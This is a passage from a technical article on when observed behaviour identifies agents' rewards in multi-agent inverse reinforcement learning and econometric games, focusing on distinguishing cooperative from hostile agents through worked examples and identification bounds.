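where ε is a small positive number. Each member now resents the other's satisfaction slightly. But U_1 equals (W_1 + ε W_2)/(1 − ε²), and the same holds for U_2 with the subscripts exchanged. Anything that raised both W_1 and W_2 would therefore raise both U_1 and U_2 too. If the household's choice was efficient before the change, it is still efficient afterwards. Every sufficiently small ε works, so a whole continuum of preferences fits the same purchases.

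The resentment has to be mild because Chiappori and Ekeland require every member to want more of every good. A large ε would make some members prefer less of a good that the others enjoy. The planner example with rewards of 3r and −r had no such restriction, so agent 2's reward could be completely opposed to agent 1's.

Chiappori and Ekeland also show that a household's purchases generically determine both members' preferences if each of the two members is the only one who consumes some good. The replacement above then fails because it would make W_1 depend on a good that only member 2 consumes, which the assumption forbids. The result therefore recovers preferences by assuming that neither member cares about the other's private consumption. They mention "caring" preferences, in which each member's welfare depends on everyone's utility, but explicitly leave aside whether these can be identified.

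They also warn against relying on identification that comes only from a formula chosen for convenience. In one model of a couple's working hours and shared spending, each member's utility is a weighted sum of logarithms. The data provide more equations than are needed to determine all the parameters. Yet a continuum of models with other formulas predicts exactly the same choices, so a good fit is no reason to trust the model's conclusions about either member's welfare.

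Changes in bargaining power can help too. Chiappori and Ekeland call variables that affect only the decision process "distribution factors", and give the examples of divorce law and the ratio of men to women. These factors change the weights on the members' utilities without changing the utilities themselves, as in the planner example where agent 2's weight rose to four.

### Whether these cases are knife-edge

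These constructions use exact values that seem unlikely, such as a private incentive of exactly 2u or a teammate whose reward is exactly −r. This is a fair criticism of the indifference construction, since 50/50 play usually needs a symmetrical game, though such games are common enough. It matters much less for the other constructions, because any hostile reward that fits the observed behaviour would give the observer the same problem.

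In the example where agent 1 picks Left 90 percent of the time, agent 2's behaviour fixes only one combination of its four reward entries. By the counting argument in the previous section, this leaves three hidden dimensions. One is a constant added to every entry. The other two are how much agent 2 gains from a match when it picks Left and when it picks Right. These two gains can each take any value independently. Agent 2's preferences are friendly if both gains are positive and hostile if both are negative. The hostile rewards that fit the record therefore fill a region as large as the friendly ones do.

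Terms that don't depend on an agent's own action alone account for a large share of the hidden rewards. An agent has one such term for each joint action of the others in each state, so if it has four actions, these terms make up a quarter of the dimensions of its reward. In a game with five agents, four actions each and ten states, each agent has 2,560 such terms. Liu and Lin's lower bound implies that if the other agents keep to one policy, at least 2,551 of these dimensions, including the constant, stay hidden however many transition laws the observer sees.

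The problem remains when the conditions hold only approximately. In Liu and Lin's airline data, the rival's behaviour does vary a little, but even the best-measured contrast that depends on the rival would need roughly 35 times as much information to narrow its interval to the range of observed behaviour.

The objection is more persuasive when it is based on simplicity. Agent 2's behaviour can be explained without a private incentive if it is cooperative, but requires a large one if it is hostile. Under the hostile reward −r + 2u, the private incentive makes Left worth 3.2 more than Right. An observer who thinks such large private incentives are rare has a reason to favour the cooperative explanation.

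The strength of this reason depends on what the observer believes about private incentives. Suppose the observer initially considers the rewards r and −r equally likely, and thinks agent 2 also has a private preference for Left over Right, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the standard deviation is 1, an endless record of the play in the example favours the cooperative explanation by about 167 to 1. If it is 5, the odds are only about 1.2 to 1. A record of one agent with one partner gives almost no information about the standard deviation, so the observer's confidence that agent 2 is friendly comes mostly from an assumption about what else agents like it tend to want.

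## Assumptions that make rewards identifiable, and what they presuppose

An observer who expects private incentives to be small has a reason to call agent 2 friendly, but no proof. Most published methods exclude some rewards outright and aim to leave only one. Several of the usual exclusions determine whether agent 2 is friendly or hostile regardless of the recorded behaviour.

### Opposed rewards built from known features

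*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* assumes that two agents have exactly opposed rewards and play logit responses at a known temperature. It also assumes that the observer knows d features of each joint action, such as whether the two agents chose the same action, and that agent 1's reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(a,b) = φ(a,b)·θ, where only the weights θ are unknown.

Take a one-shot game in which agent 1 has m actions and policy p, and agent 2 has n actions and policy q. Taking logarithms of the logit formula and subtracting the equation for each agent's first action gives

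Σ_b q(b) [φ(a,b) − φ(1,b)]·θ = lambda log(p(a)/p(1))

Σ_a p(a) [φ(a,b) − φ(a,1)]·θ = −lambda log(q(b)/q(1))

These m + n − 2 linear equations in θ have a unique solution exactly when their coefficient matrix has rank d, meaning that d of the equations have linearly independent coefficient vectors.

Opposed rewards help because agent 2's choices then carry information about the same table as agent 1's. But in a game with ten actions each, the table has 100 entries and the two policies supply only 18 equations, so 82 dimensions would remain undetermined without the features. The list of features therefore supplies most of the restrictions needed to identify the rewards.

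If there are more features than independent equations, some weights are always undetermined. Having at least as many equations as features doesn't guarantee that enough of them are independent. In the paper's simulations with two features and eight equations, the estimated payoffs converged to the true ones as the sample grew from a thousand to a million rounds. With six features and ten equations, the weights were only partially identified, and the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones. The equilibrium computed from those payoffs still converged to the true equilibrium, so checking predicted behaviour would not have revealed the error in the payoffs.

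For Markov games, the paper stacks the equations for all states and assumes that they have full rank at the current step and every later one. This assumption rules out shaping, because any combination of features that depended only on the state would cancel from every difference between actions, and the equations would not have full rank.

The paper also takes the transition probabilities to be linear in the same features, which conflicts with the rank condition. Probabilities over next states sum to 1, so some combination of the features must equal 1 everywhere. That combination cancels too, so the rank is at most d − 1 and the method can identify the reward at each step only up to a constant. This may be why the reward error in the Markov experiment fell so slowly. With ten times as much data, the error in the predicted policies fell by a factor of 2.9, close to the 3.2 expected at a square-root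 rate, but the reward error fell only from 2.46 to 1.44.

Unlike a constant, the zero-sum assumption affects whether agent 2's reward is inferred to be aligned with agent 1's or opposed to it. On the 50/50 play of the running example, a zero-sum model and a common-reward model both fit, and they give agent 2 opposite rewards. This example violates the rank condition, because the match feature drops out of every equation against a 50/50 partner, but the same ambiguity arises when the condition holds.

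Suppose both agents pick Left about 76 percent of the time at temperature 0.9, as they do in one equilibrium of the cooperative game. If there are two features, one for whether the picks match and one for whether agent 2 picks Left, both models have exactly one solution.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Agent 2's reward, common-reward model | Agent 2's reward, zero-sum model |
|---|---|---|
| Left, Left | 1 | 0.05 |
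| Right, Left | −1 | 2.05 |
| Left, Right | −1 | −0.05 |
| Right, Right | 1 | −2.05 |

The zero-sum solution is the private-incentive construction from the previous section, with agent 2 disliking matches but liking Left. With unlimited data and a full-rank matrix, an observer who wrongly assumed the game was zero-sum would recover this reward and be fully confident in it.

With the match feature alone, the zero-sum model would fail, because an agent that only wanted to avoid its partner would not favour the same action. An observer using a short list of features can therefore detect a false assumption, but not if the list includes each agent's own preferences among its actions, at least in one-shot games. In that case, the common reward lambda log p(a) + lambda log q(b) produces any observed policies p and q, and so does the zero-sum game in which agent 1 receives lambda log p(a) − lambda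 log q(b).

### An unknown temperature

The method above requires the temperature, which an observer rarely knows. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, keep the zero-sum game and the linear features but estimate the temperature lambda along with the weights θ. Dividing the equations by lambda leaves θ/lambda as the unknown, which least squares recovers. To separate θ from lambda, they assume that θ has a known length, say 1. The length of the estimated ratio then gives 1/lambda.

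They prove that this determines both θ and λ if and only if the coefficient matrix has full rank and at least one agent's play is not uniform. The second condition excludes the case where every agent plays 50/50, in which full rank would force every weight to be zero.

In a test with ten actions per agent, five features, 10,000 rounds and a true temperature of 2, the method's average error in the weights was 0.12. A method given the true temperature had an error of 0.14. Assuming a temperature of 1 raised the error to 0.50, and assuming 4 raised it to 1.04. Halving or doubling a vector of length 1 would produce errors of about 0.5 and 1, so nearly all the error from assuming the wrong temperature is in the scale of the weights.

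Misjudging the temperature therefore doesn't make a friendly agent look hostile. If the assumed length is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong in proportion, but the relative weights are still correct. Virk and colleagues confirmed this for lengths up to ten times too large or too small. The normalisation presupposes how much each agent cares about the outcome, so an agent that barely cares gets a weight vector as long as one that cares intensely. Both agents must also share one temperature, since a single rescaling cannot correct two different errors.

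### Rewards that add up agent by agent

Freihaut and Ramponi drop the zero-sum assumption and suppose instead that agent 1's reward is linearly separable:

r_1(s,a,b) = r_A(s,a) + r_B(s,b)

This shrinks the table from |S||A||B| entries to |S|(|A| + |B|). Their Proposition 4.3 gives two conditions under which they conclude that a reward shared by two environments is identifiable up to a constant.

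The first applies when the other agent follows the same policy in both environments but the transition laws differ. If the matrix built from the two laws has rank 2|S| − 1, the value functions are determined up to a constant. The average of r_B is the same in both environments, so it cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other. The observer therefore learns r_A plus the average of r_B in each state, but nothing about how r_B varies with the other agent's action.

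The second condition applies when the other agent's policies differ. It sets r_B to zero for one action in each state and requires rank 2|S|(|B| + 1) − 1. No system of this form can reach that rank if the other agent has more than one action. In any state, r_B contributes the same amount to the equation for each of agent 1's actions, so it adds at most |S| to the rank. The two value functions add at most 2|S|, so the rank is at most 3|S|. Two policies can therefore determine at most one combination of the r_B entries in each state.

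The missing part matters here because r_B is an own-action-independent term, which is where goodwill or malice can hide.

Separability also excludes any immediate incentive that depends on a teammate's action. Agent 1's gain from picking Left must be the same whether its partner picks Left or Right, so the agent in the running example cannot want to match its partner. If we fit a separable reward to agent 1's play against the partner who picks Left 70 percent of the time, we can only get the "likes Left, ignores partner" reward from the earlier table. Much of what people mean by cooperation involves the incentives that separability excludes. For example, lifting one end of a table is worthwhile only if someone lifts the other.

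In a game with several states, some of this can be recovered through the transition law, since a teammate's action may change which state agent 1's action leads to. In one-shot two-player games, none of it can be recovered, and every separable game, such as the gift game, could equally be one of shared or opposed interests.

### Rewards for states alone

Attaching rewards to states rather than actions also shrinks the table. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an agent's reward depends only on the state it arrives in, r_i(s'). The state describes every agent's situation, so the reward can still reflect how a teammate is doing.

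A short calculation shows how much this assumption can add for a logit agent. Let W(s') = r_i(s') + gamma V_i(s') be the total worth of arriving in s'. Comparing two actions a and a' in state s gives

lambda log[pi_i(a|s)/pi_i(a'|s)] = Σ_s' [P^q(s'|s,a) − P^q(s'|s,a')] W(s')

If the bracketed differences, taken over all states and pairs of actions, span |S| − 1 dimensions, behaviour determines W up to a constant. W determines the value function V_i, and subtracting gamma V_i from W gives the reward, also up to a constant. No shaping ambiguity remains, because a shaping term depends on the previous state unless its potential is constant.

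This is enough in the success example, which has two states. Staying and moving lead to different states, so the differences span the single dimension required. The observer finds that arriving in success is worth 0.9 more than arriving outside for the cooperative agent, and 0.9 less for the hostile one. The figure is 0.9 rather than 1 because the reward now comes one step sooner. The shaped reward that punished the cooperative agent for staying in success is ruled out, because it gave different amounts for staying in success and entering it.

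The assumption makes rewards identifiable by ruling out private incentives attached to an agent's own actions. It cannot represent a footballer's bonus for each pass unless the state records who passed. But if the state does record the actions, the assumption no longer helps. Zhang and colleagues point out that the prisoner's dilemma can have arrival-state rewards if the next state records the joint action. The running example then becomes a game with four such states, which requires three dimensions, but a partner with a fixed policy provides only one.

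Their stated aim is "reward compatibility", and they do not claim to identify the true reward. They look for a representative reward that makes the recorded actions more likely than alternatives, given what the agent expects the others to do. They applied the method to recordings of animals foraging together and inferred different rewards for leaders and followers. Nobody knows the animals' true rewards, so the difference could come from what the animals want or from which compatible reward the method happened to select for each.

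### Agents that respond to one another's actual moves

The averaging problem arises because each agent chooses before it sees what the others do. In the equilibrium concept used by Yu and colleagues, agents instead take turns revising their actions, each giving a logit response to the others' current actions, and the joint policy is the long-run distribution of this process. In a one-shot game, an agent's probability of playing a, given that the others play b, is then proportional to exp(r_i(a,b)/lambda).

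This would reveal the reward against each b separately. A matching agent at temperature 1 would pick Left 88.1 percent of the time when its partner was on Left and 11.9 percent when its partner was on Right, and the observer could infer both gains from these rates. Two cooperative agents would match in 88.1 percent of rounds, and their play would no longer resemble matching pennies.

If the agents in fact choose independently, the same reasoning misleads the observer. Agent 1 then picks Left 69 percent of the time whatever its partner does. Under the assumed equilibrium, this implies that Agent 1 gains 0.8 from Left in both cases and has no interest in matching. The observer again infers the separable reward, this time because of an assumption about timing.

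Yu and colleagues' method, multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a classifier for each agent to tell recorded behaviour from imitations. They split the classifier's learned score into a reward estimate and a shaping term so that the shaping term can absorb the ambiguity. They cite a single-agent result that such a split recovers the true reward up to a constant "under suitable assumptions", but they don't list these assumptions or extend them to several agents. Their theorem states that, as the data grow, a tractable substitute for the likelihood leads to the same best fit as the likelihood itself, but many rewards may share that fit. In their published training procedure, each reward estimate takes only the state and the agent's own action as inputs.

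The evidence for recovery is therefore experimental. In a version of the Keep-Away game described earlier, the learned rewards had Pearson correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 with the true rewards, compared with 0.50 and 0.39 for an earlier imitation method. In cooperative games, the rewards learned for different teammates correlated strongly, although the learner had no information that they were teammates. These results are encouraging, especially because the experts came from an ordinary training algorithm that need not produce the assumed equilibrium. But the researchers compared returns trajectory by trajectory, and a reward can correlate well with the true reward on those trajectories and still lead to wrong predictions about how the agent would treat a different partner.

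In some settings, agents respond to actions that others have already taken. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (Blevins, 2025) studies firms that get chances to act at random times, with no two moving at once. Each firm receives a flow of profit that depends on the current state, plus a one-off payoff that depends on its own choice. A firm deciding whether to enter can see who is already in the market, and the analyst doesn't need to average over simultaneous moves. This model may describe a log with precise timestamps better than a simultaneous game does, but the analyst then has to establish how often each agent reconsiders.

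### A known payoff for one action

Economists usually remove the shaping ambiguity by assuming that they know the payoff of one action in every state. A firm that stays out of a market, for instance, earns zero. In the single-agent equation, this gives

0 = lambda log pi(a_0|s) + V(s) − gamma Σ_s' P(s'|s,a_0) V(s')

for the known action a_0. There is one such equation for each state, which is exactly enough to solve for V. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, trace the result to Magnac and Thesmar's work of 2002. It also requires a known discount factor and a known distribution for the random part of choice.

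Setting an action's reward to zero is ideal if the reward really is zero. If the analyst does it for convenience, the recovered reward still fits the recorded behaviour but may fail in other environments. In the earlier example of the cooperative agent with one button to stay and one to move, suppose the observer sets the reward for the first button to zero in both states. The recovered reward is then 9 for entering success, −9 for leaving it, and zero for staying there. If the two buttons' effects are then swapped in the success state only, the true agent still remains in success 71.1 percent of the time, but the fitted agent almost always leaves, because the button for leaving now has a reward of zero and returning earns another 9.

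Aguirregabiria and colleagues report the same pattern in models of market entry. The assumption is harmless for predicting the effect of a known addition to profits, but it biases predictions about new transition laws or discount factors, sometimes enough to reverse their sign. With several firms, even the first kind of prediction can fail, because a change in one firm's profits alters its behaviour and hence the environment the others face. In a team, the assumption also means that an agent has no immediate stake in how its team is doing whenever it does nothing, because its reward is then fixed at zero.

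In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) replace the known payoff with restrictions on the payoff function's shape, for example that profits rise with demand. With J states and an unknown discount factor, the model has J + 1 more unknowns than equations, so an exact answer requires at least J + 1 additional restrictions. Inequalities can still give a range. In data on crop choices in an Iowa county, assuming only that payoffs rise with market profitability gave a range of 0.681 to 0.848 for the annual discount factor of one group of farmers, below the 0.9 to 0.99 that most studies assume.

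For games, Hao and colleagues assume that a firm's current payoff doesn't depend on other firms' past actions or on which rival takes which action. Both assumptions are natural for shops competing on a street. In a team, the first would rule out gratitude and grudges, and the second would rule out an agent that helps one teammate and undermines another.

### States that matter only to a rival

Even if we know one action's payoff in a game, we can identify only a firm's reward averaged over its rivals' actions. To identify the reward against each of those actions, economists look for a variable that affects a rival's payoff but not the firm's own. Aguirregabiria and colleagues, following Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2008), give the standard condition that each firm has such a variable, with at least as many possible values as the firm has actions.

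As the rival's variable changes, the rival's policy changes while the firm's own payoff table stays the same. Each value therefore gives a new average of the same unknown entries. Suppose that agent 2 sometimes receives a private bonus for picking Right, and that both agents know when it applies. Agent 2 picks Left 70 percent of the time without the bonus and 20 percent with it. At temperature 1, agent 1 picks Left 69.0 percent of the time in the first case and 23.1 percent in the second, so

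0.7x + 0.3y = 0.8

0.2x + 0.8y = −1.2

The only solution is x = 2 and y = −2, and the observer learns that agent 1 wants to match.

The condition presupposes that agent 1 doesn't care about agent 2's bonus. This is reasonable for competing firms, since one airline gains nothing directly from another's lower fuel bill. But when the agents might be friends or enemies, it assumes part of what we are trying to infer, because an agent that values its teammate's reward also values whatever raises it. How much this matters depends on how agent 2 earns the bonus. If agent 2 earns it by picking Right, whatever agent 1 does, then in this one-state game it adds the same amount to both of agent 1's options, and the solution remains correct. If agent 2 earns it only when the picks match, a friendly agent 1 has an extra reason to match whenever the bonus applies, so the two equations no longer share the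 same x and y.

Data that mix several equilibria can sometimes take the place of an excluded variable. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe a result by De Paula and Tang that such a mixture identifies the sign of the interaction between players. If two agents both lean Left in some episodes and both lean Right in others, and only the equilibrium has changed, each must prefer to match the other.

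It is hard to know that nothing else has changed. A hidden factor that makes Left better for both agents on some days would produce the same correlation. In two studies of market entry, allowing for lasting, unrecorded differences between markets made the estimated harm from a rival's entry significantly larger. Profitable markets attract many firms, so an analyst who doesn't know which markets are profitable sees firms entering together and underestimates how much they harm each other.

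### The assumed solution concept

The observer can also assume a type of equilibrium that itself restricts what the agents' rewards can be. In a coordination equilibrium, every agent gets the highest value it can get anywhere in the game. In an adversarial equilibrium, no agent would be worse off if the others changed their policies. Both are special kinds of Nash equilibrium. *Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning for general-sum stochastic games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) treats the inverse problem separately for these and other solution concepts.

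Suppose that both agents in the running example always pick Left. If the observer assumes a coordination equilibrium, agent 2's reward must satisfy

r_2(Left, Left) ≥ r_2(Right, Left)

where agent 1's pick comes first. Agent 2 is then at least as well off when agent 1 matches it. If the observer assumes an adversarial equilibrium, agent 2 must not lose when agent 1 switches to Right, which reverses the inequality. The record is the same in both cases, and so is the requirement that agent 2 itself has no reason to switch.

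## Observing the same agent with different teammates and in different dynamics

An observer can collect more varied data instead of making stronger assumptions. In the running example, the cooperative and hostile versions of agent 2 behave identically when agent 1 picks Left half the time, but they move in opposite directions once agent 1 favours one side.

Suppose agent 1 picks Left with probability p and agent 2 plays at temperature 1. For a cooperative agent 2, Left is worth 2p − 1 and Right is worth −(2p − 1), so agent 2's log odds of picking Left are 2(2p − 1). A hostile agent 2 has log odds of the opposite sign. At p = 0.9, the log odds are 1.6 and −1.6, so a cooperative agent 2 picks Left 83.2 percent of the time and a hostile one 16.8 percent.

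An observer who starts with even odds on the two versions can update after every round. At p = 0.9, a pick of Left multiplies the odds that agent 2 is cooperative by 0.832/0.168, or about 5, and a pick of Right divides them by the same number. In logarithms, each pick adds or subtracts 1.6. If agent 2 is in fact cooperative, the average gain per round is

0.832 × 1.6 − 0.168 × 1.6 = 1.06

The logarithm of 100 to 1 odds is 4.6, so the expected log odds exceed 4.6 after five rounds. At p = 0.51, agent 2 picks Left 51 or 49 percent of the time, and each pick shifts the log odds by only 0.04. The average gain is 0.51 × 0.04 − 0.49 × 0.04 = 0.0008, so the observer needs about 5,800 rounds.

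| Agent 1 picks Left | Cooperative agent 2 picks Left | Hostile agent 2 picks Left | Rounds for expected odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 51% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 5,800 |
| 60% | 59.9% | 40.1% | 59 |
| 70% | 69.0% | 31.0% | 16 |
| 90% | 83.2% | 16.8% | 5 |

These figures assume that agent 2's reward is either r or −r. The hostile reward with a private incentive, −r + 2u, produces exactly the cooperative behaviour at p = 0.9, and no number of rounds at that policy would distinguish it from the cooperative reward.

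Observing agent 2's response to a second policy of agent 1 distinguishes a cooperative agent 2 from a hostile one with a private incentive to pick Left. Let x be agent 2's gain from picking Left instead of Right when agent 1 picks Left, and y the same gain when agent 1 picks Right. If agent 1 picks Left with probability p, agent 2's log odds of picking Left are px + (1 − p)y, so they change by (p' − p)(x − y) when p changes to p'. A private preference for Left raises x and y equally, so it doesn't affect this change. When agent 1 goes from picking Left 90 percent of the time to 10 percent, the cooperative agent 2 goes from picking Left 83.2 percent of the time to 16.8 percent, while the hostile one goes from 83.2 to 99.2 percent.

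With agent 1's pick written first,

x − y = [r_2(Left, Left) − r_2(Right, Left)] + [r_2(Right, Right) − r_2(Left, Right)]

The first bracket is what agent 2 gains from a match when it picks Left, and the second is what it gains when it picks Right. If x − y is positive, the two gains cannot both be negative. Observing agent 2 with two policies of agent 1 is therefore enough to identify the sum of the gains. No number of policies is enough to identify each gain separately, because a reward term that doesn't depend on agent 2's own action can raise one gain and lower the other by the same amount.

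### Goodwill in a game with two rooms

With several states, such terms can affect behaviour, and more policies are needed to pin them down. Take the earlier game in which agent 1 tries to collect a prize and agent 2 decides only which of two rooms they use next. Suppose agent 2 gains g_1 when agent 1 collects the prize in the first room and g_2 when it does so in the second, and also prefers being in the first room by k. If agent 1 succeeds with probability q_1 in the first room and q_2 in the second, then at gamma = 0.9 and temperature 1 agent 2's log odds of choosing the first room are

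0.9 (k + q_1 g_1 − q_2 g_2)

There are three unknowns, and each policy of agent 1 gives one equation. The table shows how often each of four versions of agent 2 chooses the first room under three of these policies.

| Agent 2 | g_1, g_2, k | Success rates 80%, 30% | 50%, 50% | 30%, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1, 1, 0 | 61.1% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Indifferent to agent 1, likes the first room | 0, 0, 0.5 | 61.1% | 61.1% | 61.1% |
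| Hostile, likes the first room | −1, −1, 1 | 61.1% | 71.1% | 79.4% |
| Hostile in the first room, friendly in the second | −1, 4, 2.5 | 61.1% | 50.0% | 28.9% |

All four versions fit the first policy. The second policy rules out two of them, leaving the friendly version and the one whose attitude depends on the room. The third policy distinguishes between those two.

The calculation assumed that agent 2's reward doesn't depend directly on which button it presses. Agent 2 might instead receive a reward of 0.45 each time it presses the button for the first room, without caring which room it ends up in. Its log odds would then be 0.45, the same as for the version that likes being in the first room, and an observer couldn't tell the two versions apart under any policy of agent 1. Their rewards differ by a shaping term. If someone rewired the buttons so that each led to a random room, the version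 that likes the room would press both equally often, while the one that likes the button would still press it 61.1 percent of the time.

In this game, the observer can learn g_1 and g_2 without changing the dynamics. Agent 1's actions do not affect which room comes next, so a shaping term cannot depend on them and cannot be mistaken for goodwill. In most games, other agents' actions do affect the next state, so shaping can change how an agent's reward appears to depend on its teammate.

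### How many policies and how many transition laws

Liu and Lin derive a general condition on how much the transition law and the other agents' policies must vary for an observer to identify one agent's reward up to a constant. They assume that this reward stays the same and that the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the agent's random choices (for example, logit play at a known temperature).

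Observing more teammate policies cannot remove the shaping ambiguity if the reward can be any function r_i(s,a,b), because shaping leaves an agent's choices unchanged whatever the others do. Under one transition law, |S| dimensions of the reward therefore remain unidentified, and only one of them is the harmless addition of a constant.

Under two laws P and P', a change in reward can escape notice in this way only if it is a shaping term for both. Some potentials Φ and Φ' must then satisfy, for every state and joint action,

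gamma Σ_s' P(s'|s,a,b) Φ(s') − Φ(s) = gamma Σ_s' P'(s'|s,a,b) Φ'(s') − Φ'(s)

Constant potentials always do. For almost all pairs of laws, nothing else does.

New laws are equally powerless against the averaging ambiguity. An own-action-independent term d(s,b), as we saw earlier, stays hidden under every law if its average is the same in every state. When the observer sees E policies q_1, ..., q_E, this must hold for each of them, with some number c_e as the average:

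Σ_b q_e(b|s) d(s,b) = c_e for every state s

The smallest number of policies follows by counting. The term d has |S||B| entries. Requiring its |S| averages under one policy to be equal imposes |S| − 1 equations, so E policies impose at most E(|S| − 1). At least |S||B| − E(|S| − 1) dimensions therefore stay hidden. For the constant to be the only one, this number must be at most 1, which gives

E ≥ (|S||B| − 1)/(|S| − 1)

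rounded up to a whole number. Liu and Lin also construct designs with two laws and exactly this many policies in which only the constant remains hidden, so the bound is the true minimum.

The game with two rooms has two states, two actions for agent 2 and two outcomes for agent 1, so an unrestricted reward for agent 2 has eight entries. The bound is (4 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 3 policies. Under a given law, each policy gives two equations, one for each state. In a numerical example of this size, Liu and Lin find that three policies under one law give six independent equations, which leaves the constant and one shaping direction hidden. Adding a second law gives twelve equations, seven of them independent, which is the most that choices can provide because the eighth dimension is the constant. With two policies, at least two dimensions stay hidden under any number of laws.

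The formula divides by zero for a game with one state. No number of policies is enough in that case, because a reward term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action never affects its choices. The observer can still learn every difference in reward between the agent's own actions from |B| suitably varied policies, as it learned x and y from two policies above.

With many states, the minimum number of policies falls to |B| + 1, but |B| grows exponentially with the number of agents. For five agents with four actions each and ten states, an observer needs at least 285 policies to identify one agent's reward.

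### Restricting how rewards depend on the others

Analysts rarely let a reward depend on the other agents' joint action in every possible way. Liu and Lin consider rewards that depend on this action only through K known features, with weights that can vary with the state and the agent's own action. K then replaces |B| in the formula. The table gives the minimum for a game with ten states and an agent whose four teammates have two actions each.

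| How the reward depends on the teammates | K | Policies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 |
| On how many of them act, with a fixed effect for each | 2 | 3 |
| On each of them separately | 5 | 6 |
| On each of them and on each pair | 11 | 13 |
| In any way | 16 | 18 |

These restrictions allow a wider range of rewards than the linearly separable ones in the previous section. The weights can depend on the agent's own action, so the agent can still want to match a teammate. But if the reward depends on each teammate separately, it cannot depend on whether two of them work together. If the agent has only one teammate, and that teammate has two actions, this condition rules out no rewards.

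Any such restriction with K below |B| also means that one transition law can be enough. Under most laws, a nonconstant shaping term depends on the others' joint action in a way that the features cannot express, so the restriction rules it out. Using only one law may require more policies, however. For example, if the reward ignores the others' actions, the observer needs either two laws and one policy or one law and two policies.

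### Policies that differ too little

These counts don't measure precision, since they include policies that are too similar to be useful. Liu and Lin prove a limit on precision for every design whose policies are close together. Let η be the largest distance between any agent's observed policy and a common baseline, measured as the sum of absolute differences in action probabilities. Let d be the largest number of other agents whose actions jointly affect the reward. If the design identifies the reward, the change in reward that is hardest to detect shifts behaviour by at most a constant times η^d. The number of observations needed for a given precision therefore grows at least as fast as 1/η^(2d).

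The exponent comes from the assumption that agents randomise independently. Suppose an agent's reward rises by 1 when two teammates choose the same action and falls by 1 when they differ. If one teammate picks Left 55 percent of the time and the other picks Left half the time, the average effect is zero. If both pick Left 55 percent of the time, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With three such teammates whose actions matter jointly, it is 0.001. Shrinking the differences between policies to a tenth of their size therefore multiplies the data needed by 100 when each teammate matters separately, by 10,000 when pairs matter, and by 100 million when four matter jointly.

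In the running example, Agent 1's imbalance between Left and Right is 0.2 at 60 percent and 0.02 at 51 percent. Because the imbalance is 10 times smaller at 51 percent, the observer needs about 10², or 100, times as many rounds.

Observing the agent under more transition laws does not relax the limit, because the limit comes from a term that does not depend on the agent's own action. When the other agents' policies are all similar, this term's average stays close to zero in every state, and no transition law can magnify it by more than the earlier factor of 2 gamma/(1 − gamma).

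Liu and Lin simulated 2,000 markets with one rival. As the spread of the rival's policies fell from 0.40 to 0.02, the width of the confidence interval for a payoff that depends on the rival grew from 0.30 to 8.77. The width for a payoff that does not depend on the rival stayed at about 0.11.

The same problem arises in their airline data, which they use to estimate how American's payoff from serving a route depends on whether Southwest also serves it. Liu and Lin divide the data into six groups, by two periods and three bands of route distance, and treat Southwest's behaviour in each group as a separate policy. The state consists of demand and what each airline did in the previous quarter, which gives 12 states and 48 payoff entries. The formula requires only three policies, but having six does not remove the problem.

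The six groups give 72 equations, but only 42 are independent, so five dimensions remain unidentified besides the constant. Recording the previous joint action in the state makes identification harder, because every law then carries that action into the next state and the laws can differ only in how the rest of the state evolves. Liu and Lin prove that under any two such laws, the number of unidentified dimensions is at least the number of values the rest of the state can take.

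Even the payoffs that pass the algebraic test are estimated imprecisely. The interval of 52.7 logit units mentioned earlier, against an observed range of 8.9, is for the best-measured contrast that depends on Southwest. The best-measured contrast that doesn't depend on Southwest still has an interval of 9.0. A model in which American's payoffs don't depend on Southwest also can't be rejected, because its test statistic is 87.5 and the rejection threshold is 106.0.

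Much of the apparent variation in Southwest's policy may be chance. The measured spread is 1.24 out of a maximum of 2, but the median cell contains eight observations, and correcting for sampling noise reduces the spread to 0.68. Under three of the five definitions of states and groups that Liu and Lin tried, the spread was no larger than noise alone would produce. An analyst can run this check before estimating any payoffs because it uses only the rival's behaviour.

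### One agent in two environments

The idea of combining environments comes from research on single agents. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments identify a logit agent's reward up to a constant if their transition laws or discount factors differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that an analyst can check directly. The same reward must satisfy the logit equation in both environments, so subtracting one equation from the other eliminates it:

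V_1(s) − gamma_1 Σ_s' P_1(s'|s,a) V_1(s') − V_2(s) + gamma_2 Σ_s' P_2(s'|s,a) V_2(s') = lambda log[pi_2(a|s)/pi_1(a|s)]

Here the subscripts index the environments. The system has |S||A| equations for the 2|S| values of V_1 and V_2. One combination of constants always cancels, so the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank of the system is 2|S| − 1.

In one test, an agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, and the environment sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random step to a neighbouring square. Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant from two environments, one where this happened 40 percent of the time and one where it happened 20 percent of the time. Two agents with different discount factors in the same environment were also enough.

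However many environments an observer sees, it cannot learn an agent's reward for a part of the state that neither the agent nor the rest of the state affects. For example, an agent may prefer sunny days, but it collects the same total reward from them whatever it does, so its behaviour does not reveal the preference. Similarly, in a game, if a teammate's welfare is part of the state and evolves in this way, the observer cannot learn whether the agent wants that teammate to do well.

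Even without identifying the reward, the observer may still be able to predict what the agent will do. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the observed environments gives the right policy in a new one if and only if watching the agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid with wind, they could not identify the reward however many experts they observed. But after four experts in different wind conditions, further experts added no information, and an agent trained on the recovered reward behaved optimally under winds that none of the four had faced.

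The running example has the same property. Once the observer has learned x and y from two of agent 1's policies, it can predict how agent 2 will play with any partner, whatever the probability that the partner picks Left. The observer still does not know agent 2's reward for a match on each side, but agent 2's choices do not depend on those rewards.

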